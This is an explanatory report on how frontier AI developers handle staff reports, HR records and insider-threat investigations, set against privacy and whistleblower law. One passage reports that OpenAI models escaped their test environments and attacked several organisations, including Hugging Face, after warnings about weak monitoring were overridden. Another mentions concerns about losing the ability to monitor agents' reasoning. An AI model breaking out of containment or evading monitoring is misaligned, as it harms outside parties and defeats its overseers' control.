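| Investigation record | Medical information | The state regulator |

The employer must keep both the investigation record and the log for at least five years. The investigation record may name the person who made the threat. The log must describe the incident in detail but must not name that person. In a small research team, colleagues may recognise who was involved from the description, so whoever writes it needs to take care.

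An employer can also ask a court for a restraining order against someone who has made a credible threat. A temporary order generally lasts up to 21 days. To issue an order lasting up to three years, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence of violence or a credible threat. If the person still works for the company, the judge must hear evidence about its decision to keep, discipline or dismiss them, so HR's handling of the case becomes part of the proceedings. Since 2025, employers must first give the employee who was threatened a chance to decline to be named in the order.

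Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, is drafting more detailed rules on workplace violence and lists 31 December 2026 as the deadline for adopting them. It was still revising the draft at the end of October, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Updates General Industry Workplace Violence Draft for Third Time This Year* (2026). The law firm Ogletree notes that the July draft would require employers to offer trauma counselling to individuals, which an employee assistance programme could provide. The same counselling service might then treat both the victim of a threat and the colleague who made it, and would need to keep their information separate.

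### Purpose and necessity in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's very similar version apply to almost everything an employer records about its staff. Purpose limitation means an employer must collect information for a specific, stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Necessity means it may use no more information than the purpose requires, and must choose a less intrusive method if one would work as well. Employers can rarely avoid these limits by asking staff to consent, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

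An employer needs a further justification, from a short list, to use health data. It may use the data to meet duties under employment law, for example, or to protect someone's life when that person cannot consent. Occupational health staff may use it to assess whether an employee is fit for work, and they can usually give the employer their conclusion without the diagnosis.

In October 2020 Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the clothing retailer H&M about €35.3 million over notes that managers kept on employees' private lives at a service centre in Nuremberg. Since at least 2014, team leaders there had held "welcome back" talks with employees returning from holiday or sick leave, and had recorded their holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses. Some managers also learned about family problems and religious beliefs through casual conversation. Managers stored many of these notes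 on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read some of them. The company used the notes with performance data to build profiles for decisions about employees. Staff found out in October 2019, when a configuration error made the notes visible across the company for several hours.

An integrated threat team would have a more serious purpose than H&M's managers did, and could restrict access far more tightly. But its file might be uncomfortably similar to theirs, with illness, family trouble and work performance recorded in one place. To defend it, a developer would need to show why each item was necessary for a particular inquiry, because possible future usefulness would not meet the test of necessity.

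These rules still apply when the data leaves Europe. If a developer's London office sends HR records to a threat team in San Francisco, it needs a lawful basis for sharing them and a recognised safeguard for the transfer, such as standard contract terms. A global hub would therefore need either to set different access rules for different employees or to apply the European rules to everyone.

### Monitoring and emergencies

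In its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) allows monitoring for security, but expects employers to tell staff what they monitor and why, and to prefer the least intrusive method. Employers must assess the impact in advance if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to workers' rights. Covert monitoring is for exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct, and needs approval from senior management. A developer could probably justify detailed logs of who copies model weights, but would find it much harder to justify recording every employee's whole screen.

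The ICO allows more sharing in emergencies. Under its 2024 guidance on mental health at work, if someone risks serious harm to themselves or others because of their mental health, employers should share what is necessary and proportionate without delay with emergency services or health professionals. They may also contact the person's family where appropriate. The ICO advises employers to plan for this beforehand, so that managers don't have to work out the law during a crisis. This emergency guidance does not support making a permanent entry about the person in an insider-threat database.

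Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data such as facial expressions, voice or typing rhythm. In guidelines published that month, the European Commission interpreted safety as protecting life and health, not as protecting property from theft or fraud. A developer therefore could not run emotion-recognition software on camera footage from its Paris office to find resentful engineers who might steal its models. The ban would not cover software that judged mood only from the words in chat messages, because text is not biometric data, but the GDPR would still apply.

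### Three situations

Suppose the engineer tells HR that she has bipolar disorder and asks to start work at noon. In California, HR should put the diagnosis in a separate medical file and tell her manager only about the new hours. Security does not need the diagnosis either. It may need her working hours, so that an analyst does not mistake a late login for a sign of theft, and HR can supply them as an ordinary change of schedule. HR should not call the change an accommodation, because the EEOC treats that as disclosing that she probably has a disability. Sharing the information in the same way would also suit the UK and the EU.

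If an employee messages a colleague that he will bring a gun to the office on Monday, whoever receives the report should immediately give security the message, the sender's name and the names of anyone he threatened. HR can add his work schedule, any earlier threats and whether he is about to lose his job. The company can call the police and suspend his access on the basis of the message alone, without knowing whether he is ill. If HR knows of a diagnosis, it should keep that out of the investigation record and involve a medical professional if the company needs to assess a direct threat. In Britain, the ICO's emergency guidance would support telling a crisis team about a known condition if that would help the team respond safely.

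The third employee has access to model weights and is about to start a performance improvement plan. The plan is not medical information, and no American law generally prevents HR from telling security about it. Privacy principles in California and Europe favour a short message saying that the employee's role is under review and asking security to check whether the current access is still necessary. Security does not need the manager's criticisms. In Europe, the developer should also document why it needs the alert. Such alerts would be easier to justify for the few people who can copy the weights than for the whole workforce.

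If the employee responds by disclosing a disability, the EEOC's *Applying Performance and Conduct Standards to Employees with Disabilities* suggests that the employer can postpone the plan while it considers an accommodation. HR can tell security the new date without giving the reason. If the employee has recently raised a safety concern, whistleblower law, including California's SB 53, may also restrict what the company does next.

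## How do frontier AI developers route and investigate reports now?

OpenAI has published its policy on reports from staff, and Anthropic has published part of its own. Google, Meta and xAI keep most of theirs private. The published policies are whistleblowing policies, so they mainly cover where to take a concern and how the company protects the person who raises it. They contain much less about the accused colleague, or about whether anyone compares reports.

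### Misconduct reports at OpenAI

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy, dated 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026), replaced a three-page document from 2024. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates the 13-page replacement as the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy from any frontier AI developer.

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from AI safety concerns. It defines misconduct as behaviour that breaks the law or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. Its examples include embezzlement, bullying, bypassing access controls, leaking to the media and failing to disclose outside activities. Interpersonal problems count only if they involve a breach of law or policy.

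Employees can take a misconduct report to their manager, compliance, HR or employee relations, legal, or the Global Security Investigations team. They can also use the Integrity Line, which accepts anonymous reports, and some countries have a grievance committee. OpenAI then handles the report roughly as follows:

1. It aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. If there is a credible allegation that someone broke the law or a policy, the lead investigator typically comes from compliance, employee relations, security or Security Legal, and often works with HR. In serious cases the company may also notify its Audit Committee.
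3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a breach occurred.
4. The investigator discusses the findings with people who need to know, such as HR, and then agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
5. OpenAI updates the person who made the report within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and tells them when it has resolved the matter.
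6. After cases of retaliation, discrimination, harassment or a hostile workplace, it may contact that person again 30 to 45 days later.

The choice of lead investigator could change how a case unfolds, because employee relations and security tend to differ over how soon to confront an employee. The policy has no rule for choosing between them when a report fits both, such as when an engineer has threatened a colleague and copied restricted files.

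### When does one team tell another?

OpenAI tells staff that whoever receives a misconduct report will pass it on if they can't resolve it themselves. This referral threshold is poor for finding patterns because it depends on whether the recipient can resolve the report, not on whether another team holds related information. An HR adviser who settles a quarrel between two engineers has no reason under this rule to mention it to security. Managers have a somewhat broader duty to escalate issues promptly through the proper channels.

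Suppose the engineer from the earlier sections worked at OpenAI. Her undeclared work for a foreign start-up would count as a possible conflict of interest, so compliance could investigate. Her late-night download would be a matter for security if it looked like a breach of the rules on restricted data. But her slipping work and her quarrels would probably stay with her manager and HR, since neither is misconduct. Her friend's call to the counselling line would not come under the policy.

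Once compliance had opened a case about the start-up, an investigator could still put much of this together by asking security for her download records and HR for her reviews. But that would happen only if one of the reports was credible enough on its own to justify an investigation. An integrated threat team could act on several signs even if none would justify an investigation alone.

OpenAI also warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. This is reasonable because an investigator needs something to check, and it protects employees from inquiries based on gossip. But a vague report may become useful when a second one arrives. OpenAI encourages people to come forward even if they aren't sure they saw misconduct, but its policy does not specify whether anyone keeps vague reports and compares them with later ones.

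Information in a report, including names, goes only to people who strictly need to know. An integrated team can follow that rule, as CISA's guidance for critical infrastructure shows, but the rule can also stop separate teams from sharing information. An investigator looking into the download may well need to know about the start-up, but can't ask for that information without knowing it exists.

Another gap involves contractors, whom OpenAI asks to report first to their own employer if the concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and isn't an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate", for instance if the conduct happened at OpenAI's offices or threatened its business. Aaron Alexis's employer did not report him to the government, even though it had a firmer duty to report than this.

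Rules also differ between countries. In the EU, OpenAI will not reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires it. AIWI notes that this consent rule appears only in the EU appendix. In India, any report of sexual harassment goes to an internal committee for an inquiry under Indian law. An integrated team in San Francisco therefore could not assume it may see the same details about every employee.

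### AI safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussions about research, products and launches, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to compliance or use the Integrity Line. From there the process differs from a misconduct case in nearly every respect:

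| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who handles it | Compliance, employee relations, security or Security Legal, often with HR | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
| What they try to establish | Whether someone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement within two business days (an aim); update within 30 days | None |
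| Where it can go | The appropriate manager; the Audit Committee in serious cases | Senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee |

It makes sense to treat safety concerns differently because researchers often disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to release, and a formal investigation would turn a technical argument into an accusation. Compliance can send a serious concern to a board committee without anyone having to prove wrongdoing. But the person who raises a safety concern isn't given a date for an answer. Compliance commits only to following up and saying when the review has ended.

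The boundary between the two routes is hard to apply. OpenAI treats any violation of AI safety law as misconduct, but a violation of its own AI safety policies counts only if it is intentional. A colleague who discovers that a researcher skipped a required test usually can't tell whether the researcher forgot, misunderstood the rule or chose to ignore it. An investigator would normally find that out, but under the policy the answer determines whether there should be an investigation. Compliance oversees reviews of safety concerns and also investigates misconduct, so it could move a report from one route to the other, but the policy has no procedure for doing so.

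AIWI found that the new policy significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the old one. It welcomed the central role for compliance, since company lawyers previously had more control, but found it unclear how independent compliance is from legal, HR and executives. It also found no way to appeal an outcome, no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders, and no commitment to the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice, but employees deciding whether to speak up can't rely on that.

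### Anthropic's published and unpublished rules

Anthropic has published only its policy for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes the first public version, from December 2025. Staff could report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, Jared Kaplan at the time, and could do so anonymously through an outside company's software. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went directly to Anthropic's president.

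That rule stopped the officer from handling a complaint against himself, and it is more specific than OpenAI's general check for conflicts of interest. However, the president is also a company executive and may share the officer's interest in a launch going ahead. A board committee would be further removed from launch decisions.

Anthropic gave staff an updated version in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Anthropic says the update adds reporting channels and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible breaches. Informal inquiries could bring in weaker signs than a formal process would, because an employee who isn't sure whether a colleague's shortcut broke the rules can ask about it without accusing anyone.

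Anthropic handles all other reports under an internal whistleblowing policy that it has not released. The company told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that this policy broadly covers violations of law, company policies and its own standards, so it presumably applies to harassment, fraud, leaks and undisclosed work for a foreign company. Outsiders can therefore read how Anthropic handles a claim that it broke its safety commitments, but not how it would handle most reports about a colleague.

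Anthropic employees also have an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, according to Anthropic's Transparency Hub. Some incidents could fit more than one route. If a researcher moved model weights out of a secure environment, a colleague might see it as a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a breach of an ordinary security rule, or an emergency, and each interpretation could send the report to a different team.

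Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has committed to checking compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI calls this commitment a first among frontier AI developers. If Anthropic published the results, outsiders could start to judge whether the reporting channel works.

### What Google, Meta and xAI disclose

Most of what outsiders know about the other developers comes from surveys by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The companies describe their own rules in these surveys, and outsiders can't check the descriptions against documents that remain private.

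| Developer | What it has made public | What it has told the institute about its private rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, which lists reporting channels and bans retaliation | Anonymous reporting with technical protection; acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90 |
| Meta | A code of conduct that summarises its whistleblower policy; an online Integrity Line | All staff can read the full policy; Meta is developing a protocol for reports about catastrophic AI risk |
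| xAI | A statement that staff may warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety | The policy covers only breaches of law; anonymous reporting without specific technical protection; no deadlines |

Google's answers date from late 2025, and in 2026 it reported no changes. Its stated deadlines are stricter than OpenAI's because they include one for the final outcome. Google also told the Future of Life Institute that staff may go to regulators or other outsiders if it misses its deadlines. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so its details may be out of date.

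xAI's scope is the narrowest. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous but can't identify a broken law would be outside the policy as xAI described it. Meta's planned protocol would cover breaches of its own AI safety framework as well as specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Every report would ultimately reach an internal governance function, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. These people should have the expertise to judge a report and the authority to act on it. But a report that a team had skipped tests to meet a launch date might then reach the executive who wanted that date.

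OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI said in late 2025 that their whistleblowing functions could open investigations without management's approval, even into senior managers, and hire outside experts. Outsiders can do little to confirm this strong claim of independence, as AIWI's doubts about OpenAI show.

The surveys also focus on the person who makes a report. None of the 16 whistleblowing questions covers what security learns from HR or what happens to an employee whom colleagues suspect. Companies can score well on these questions with either narrow teams or a hub.

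### What is known about insider-risk teams

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding list of security measures it planned for its more dangerous models. These included training staff about insider risk, a structured insider-threat programme to encourage reporting, and an in-house security team with expertise in the subject. It also planned to collect its main security logs in one system, watch who opened model weights, and plant fake weights to catch intruders.

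Apart from the encouragement to report, nearly all of this information comes from computers. The plan contains nothing about performance reviews, complaints or other HR records. Much of the plan would work even if nobody knew which employee was dangerous. For example, Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to model weights, which makes theft harder for any engineer, resentful or not.

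In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of threats that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. A revised footnote extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The change doesn't mean that Anthropic stopped trying to catch such people.

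OpenAI has a security investigations team that takes misconduct reports directly from staff, so some warnings about colleagues reach security without going through HR first. It has also trained employees to recognise approaches by spies. Its more recent changes are to its systems. A source told Reuters that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure (November 2026 report, republished by NDTV). OpenAI says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

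Better access controls make a company less dependent on warnings about individuals, and they don't require it to investigate anyone's private life. They help less against an insider who misuses access the job requires, as two criminal cases illustrate.

### Linwei Ding and Google's trade secrets

In March 2024, federal agents arrested Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. Prosecutors accused him of stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for two companies based in China, according to the Justice Department. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The jury found that he had stolen thousands of pages for the benefit of the People's Republic of China, the department announced.

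The case involved two signs that different departments usually handle. Copying hundreds of files can leave traces in security's logs, while employees should declare an outside job to a manager or to compliance. Either could be innocent by itself, but an engineer who does both and hides the outside job is much more worrying.

This makes Ding's case a plausible example of what pooling could catch, and more relevant to an AI developer than the shootings and the air crash in the earlier inquiries. But prosecutors had to prove what Ding did, not what each team at Google knew or when, so the verdict doesn't show that two departments each held part of the evidence. And if nobody at Google knew about the Chinese companies, compliance would have had nothing to share with security until someone investigated.

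### The recorder at OpenAI

The second case has not been proven. Federal agents arrested the engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October 2026, and prosecutors charged him with illegally using an electronic device to intercept conversations. The Times of Israel reported that Alfozan, a Saudi national, has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer denies suggestions of foreign subterfuge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026).

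Prosecutors allege that Alfozan installed the recorder on 28 September in a conference room where OpenAI's leaders met with each other and with government officials. Two days later, the company's security team found the thumb-sized device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI says it used its own AI product to identify who had put it there, then dismissed Alfozan and told the FBI. It has no indication that he improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

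CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes a later court filing with many more alleged signs. Together with those already public, they show how few the company could have seen in advance:

| Alleged sign | Who could have seen it before security found the device |
|---|---|
| Searches of an internal AI tool about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and their meetings with Saudi ministers | Anyone at OpenAI who reviewed the tool's logs |
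| Camera footage of him near the room | Security |
| His role at a venture capital firm in Riyadh | Compliance, if he declared it or someone looked |
| Messages from a Saudi royal urging him to join an AI venture | Nobody at OpenAI, unless he mentioned them |
| Questions to a chatbot about building a recorder, asked through his wife's account | The chatbot's provider |
| Photographs of at least one other hidden recorder | Nobody, unless he showed them to someone |
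| A one-way flight to Riyadh on 12 October | The airline; HR might have learned of his plans if he had resigned |

OpenAI could probably have assembled the internal searches, some footage and perhaps an outside role, but the messages and photographs that make the allegations look much more serious were on Alfozan's phone. An integrated threat team would have needed to act without them, on evidence that could all have innocent explanations. Alfozan had spoken about hoping to work in the Saudi tech industry one day, so he might have been curious about his employer's dealings with Saudi Arabia.

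If the team had treated Saudi connections alone as suspicious, it would also have flagged other Saudi staff who had done nothing wrong. That could have exposed the company to a discrimination claim, and colleagues from other countries would have noticed. A narrower rule, such as reviewing anyone who searches for executives' movements without a work reason, would fit the alleged conduct better and apply to everyone.

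The case supports physical searches and good logs more than it supports pooling reports about people. Once the security team had the device, it could work backwards from one room and a short period. Before that, it would have had to pick one engineer out of the whole workforce without knowing what he might be planning. Anthropic's 2024 plan included regular sweeps for hidden recording equipment, which do not require suspecting anyone.

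### Staff warnings about OpenAI's own security

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people told Reuters, in the same report that NDTV republished, that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board over the years. Some of those staff came away convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

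OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, which let many employees see details of one another's projects. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search a repository that large. Employees also modified the tools used to test new models, and the company did not always check those changes for security flaws.

In 2023, after an outsider broke into OpenAI, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner sent some board members a memo warning that China could infiltrate the company. OpenAI later dismissed him. The company says it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and doesn't store model weights in the shared repository.

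In a more specific warning, two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's copy of a September 2026 New York Times report. Executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked several organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face.

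OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. The two employees had followed the route its policy recommends by raising the issue with the people doing the work. If they had gone to compliance instead, it would have examined whether the right people were deciding with enough information. The executives had the authority to decide and had read the warning, so compliance could have concluded that the process was sound. It could also have sent the matter to the board's safety committee, but the policy leaves that choice to compliance and its experts.

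These warnings, like the complaints about Hasan before Fort Hood, had already reached people with the power to act, so an integrated threat team would not have helped. A company that combines all reports about its staff could still ignore concerns that staff raise about the company.

These accounts come mostly from anonymous sources who spoke after things had gone wrong, and journalists rarely write about warnings that turned out to be mistaken. The emails are stronger evidence because The New York Times saw them and employees wrote them before the attack. They show that executives knew about the worry and chose to keep to the schedule, though they don't prove that more monitoring would have stopped the models.

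### Do HR and security share their files?

No public document shows whether HR and security combine their files at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Any of them might have an integrated threat team that meets every week, or might have each department handle its own cases. It is also unclear whether HR tells security when someone with access to model weights resigns or starts a performance improvement plan, which would be among the easiest facts to share.

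OpenAI's policy, which provides the best clues, assigns each report to one lead team that brings in others as needed. As written, this resembles narrow teams more than a hub. But compliance manages the Integrity Line and tracks the concerns that staff raise through the review process. If it can search those cases by name, it could notice when three people report the same colleague for different reasons. It might not see problems that a manager or HR had settled informally, or security alerts that no one had reported.

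Outsiders also do not know how many reports these companies receive, how many they investigate, or how often the accused person turns out to be innocent. OpenAI commits to being fair to both the subjects of reports and the people who make them, but its policy has no rule on when the accused person learns of the allegation, how they can contest the findings, or how long the company keeps the file.

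Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the exact behaviour that triggers an alert would help a thief avoid detection. But a company could disclose which departments see a report, and under what conditions, without revealing what triggers its alerts. The US government, which has more dangerous adversaries than most companies do, publishes its minimum standards for insider-threat programmes, including the kinds of HR records that its hubs receive.

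Combined files would also be a target. A foreign intelligence service looking for recruits would find a list of engineers with debts, grievances or drinking problems very useful. The 2023 intruder at OpenAI got into its internal Slack channels, though OpenAI says these were all open to the whole company. In July 2026 outside researchers broke into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached some internal systems, and in October a security start-up said it had gained access to Anthropic's Slack. A developer that pools its reports would have to protect them about as carefully as its model weights.

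## How are people who raise safety concerns kept from being treated as threats?

An employee preparing to report an employer can leave much the same traces as one preparing to steal from it. Both may be unhappy at work, copy documents they rarely open and talk to outsiders. Suppose the engineer's late-night download was a set of test results she wanted to attach to a complaint about an unsafe model. Her quarrels with the team might have been about that model, but the security log would look the same as if she were stealing the results.

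Whether an employee who collects files is raising a safety concern or poses a threat depends on what she means to do with them and who will receive them. An investigator can often find that out only by reading her messages, which may reveal her complaint to the managers it criticises. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read the messages of five of its own scientists.

### The FDA's surveillance of its scientists

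From 2007, scientists in the FDA's medical devices centre complained that managers were pressing them to approve unsafe devices for detecting cancer. They wrote to Congress, to Barack Obama's transition team and to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that protects government whistleblowers. In 2009 and 2010, The New York Times published articles that drew on internal documents about devices still under review. The manufacturers protested, because the FDA must keep much of what they submit confidential.

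Managers had some reason to suspect Robert Smith, a medical officer. The second article quoted him, and an earlier audit had found that he alone had opened certain leaked files without a valid reason, according to the *Review of the Food and Drug Administration’s Computer Monitoring of Certain Employees* (2014) by the Office of Inspector General at HHS, the FDA's parent department. On 22 April 2010, a day after a complaint from GE Healthcare reached the centre's executive officer, a contractor remotely installed software on Smith's laptop that captured his screen every few seconds and recorded his keystrokes. The contractor's staff also copied his hard drive and a personal memory stick he had plugged in.

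They searched this material for terms connected with the leaked applications and for signs that Smith was ghostwriting his subordinates' reports, which supervisors had complained about. The leak inquiry therefore also covered a job performance question that a manager could have settled by talking to him.

In June the contractor sent the FDA an interim report that sorted Smith's contacts into groups. It called Smith and two others the "point men" and listed a member of Congress and congressional staff as "ancillary" subjects. Managers extended the monitoring to four more scientists, partly because of whom Smith had emailed.

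The software captured draft whistleblower complaints and correspondence with lawyers, Congress and the Office of Special Counsel, according to *Limitless Surveillance at the FDA* (2014), a joint staff report by the House Oversight Committee and Senator Chuck Grassley's office. By October 2011, three of the five scientists had lost their posts and the FDA had moved to dismiss a fourth, whom it later rehired temporarily. In May 2012, another contractor posted about 80,000 pages of the captured material on a public website, where it stayed for six days.

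The two official reviews agreed that the FDA had no policy on monitoring and took no legal advice before it started, but they differed on how bad this was. The inspector general thought the suspicion of leaking was reasonable, and noted that the devices centre later apologised to several companies after concluding that an employee had emailed their confidential information to outsiders. He found no evidence that anyone had designed the monitoring to catch messages to Congress, which the software captured because it captured everything. But he found no sign that managers had considered any other method.

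The congressional staff went further, judging the surveillance unlawful to the extent that it covered communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. They also noted that it never identified who had leaked to the newspapers. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that the inspector general had found no evidence of retaliation, according to Government Executive's *FDA on Defensive for Snooping on Employees’ Computers* (2014). That finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because the inspector general declined to judge the legality of the surveillance while it was before the courts, and he never heard from the scientists, whose lawyer did not answer his requests.

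The surveillance of Smith continued even though people spotted the whistleblower problem almost at once. On 23 April, the day after the software went in, the FDA's criminal investigators advised sending the case to the inspector general because Smith was involved in whistleblower disputes with the centre. In May the inspector general declined to act, citing the whistleblower law and a lack of evidence of any crime.

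Jeffrey Shuren, the centre's director, testified that the FDA's commissioner had earlier told the internal affairs office not to investigate employees who had made allegations against the agency. The instruction was presumably meant to protect whistleblowers, but in this case it helped leave the inquiry to IT contractors and to managers of the centre the scientists had accused, who had no formal training in investigations.

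### Leopold Aschenbrenner and OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for alleged leaking, according to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* in The Information. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the memo about Chinese espionage. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what information the two had supposedly leaked.

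Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that June that HR gave him a formal warning after he took his security concerns to the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. He also described an interrogation about his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI later accused him of sharing a document that contained sensitive information, which he denies. He said the company told him that raising his concerns with the board was a reason for his dismissal.

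OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's views on security led to his dismissal and disagrees with many of his claims, according to Afisha Daily's *NYT узнала о взломе внутренней переписки OpenAI*, a Russian summary of a New York Times article. OpenAI may also have had other reasons to mistrust him. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter calling for the board's resignation, and cautions that his account is only one side of the story. OpenAI has not published the investigation's findings, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have dismissed a less troublesome researcher for sharing the same document.

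If his account is right, his case combined a security concern, an HR record and a leak inquiry. A warning from HR normally counts as an independent sign of trouble, but this one would have been a result of his memo. An integrated threat team that saw a critical memo, a disciplinary record and a suspected leak might count three signs against him, although the memo and the disciplinary record came from the same act of speaking up. This is the problem of coinciding errors from the worked example, and here the employer would have caused them to coincide.

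### Searching for leakers

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's security team uses a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. Staff give the system the text of a news article about the company's internal affairs. It can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*. It then suggests files or channels that contain the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

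A search that starts from one article is narrower than the FDA's constant screenshots, but it could still point to the wrong people. If the article is about a neglected safety problem, the closest matches will probably include messages from staff who complained about that problem internally, because they had access, cared about the subject and may have used the same words. A leaker who only read the messages might leave less evidence. The search might also bring up a draft complaint or a message to compliance, which the security team would then have read.

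The question of what counts as leaking came up again that autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company says an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it also says the decision was "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out".

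The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how the company's models came to attack Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its AI agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

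In UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, Wang says the stated reason in her case was her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting work and had asked IT to revoke. She says she then opened a confidential message by accident in a phone app and told the executive soon afterwards. In a security log, this could look like an employee spying on her superiors.

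OpenAI says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the letter describes, and it may have good privacy reasons for not publishing the evidence. But talking to METR was part of Korbak's job, so whether he breached trust depends on what he sent and whether he had permission. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, the outside contacts were coordinated with board members and senior executives. If colleagues can't learn which messages OpenAI considered a breach, the cautious ones will probably stop talking to outside evaluators.

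### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main American law written for this situation. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against "covered employees" who report certain dangers, and from using contracts or policies to silence them. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities would normally qualify, but contractors and most product engineers would not.

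SB 53 protects an employee's report if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the developer has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The employee can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

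Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

- They must provide an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously.
- They must update the person who reported every month on the investigation and on what the company has done.
- They must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

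An employee who sues must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. This demanding standard gives a company good reason to write down its evidence before it acts.

SB 53 has large gaps, though. Its list of recipients doesn't include METR or journalists, so it might protect what Korbak told his managers but not what he told METR. The law also has no rule keeping reports away from the security team, and it doesn't settle whether opening an investigation is itself retaliation. The HHS Office of Inspector General read the whistleblower statute for federal employees as broad enough to count targeted surveillance as a punishment.

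Staff outside SB 53's definition are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government or to a superior. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation if the employer punishes someone within 90 days of such a report, until the employer gives a legitimate reason. But section 1102.5 doesn't protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

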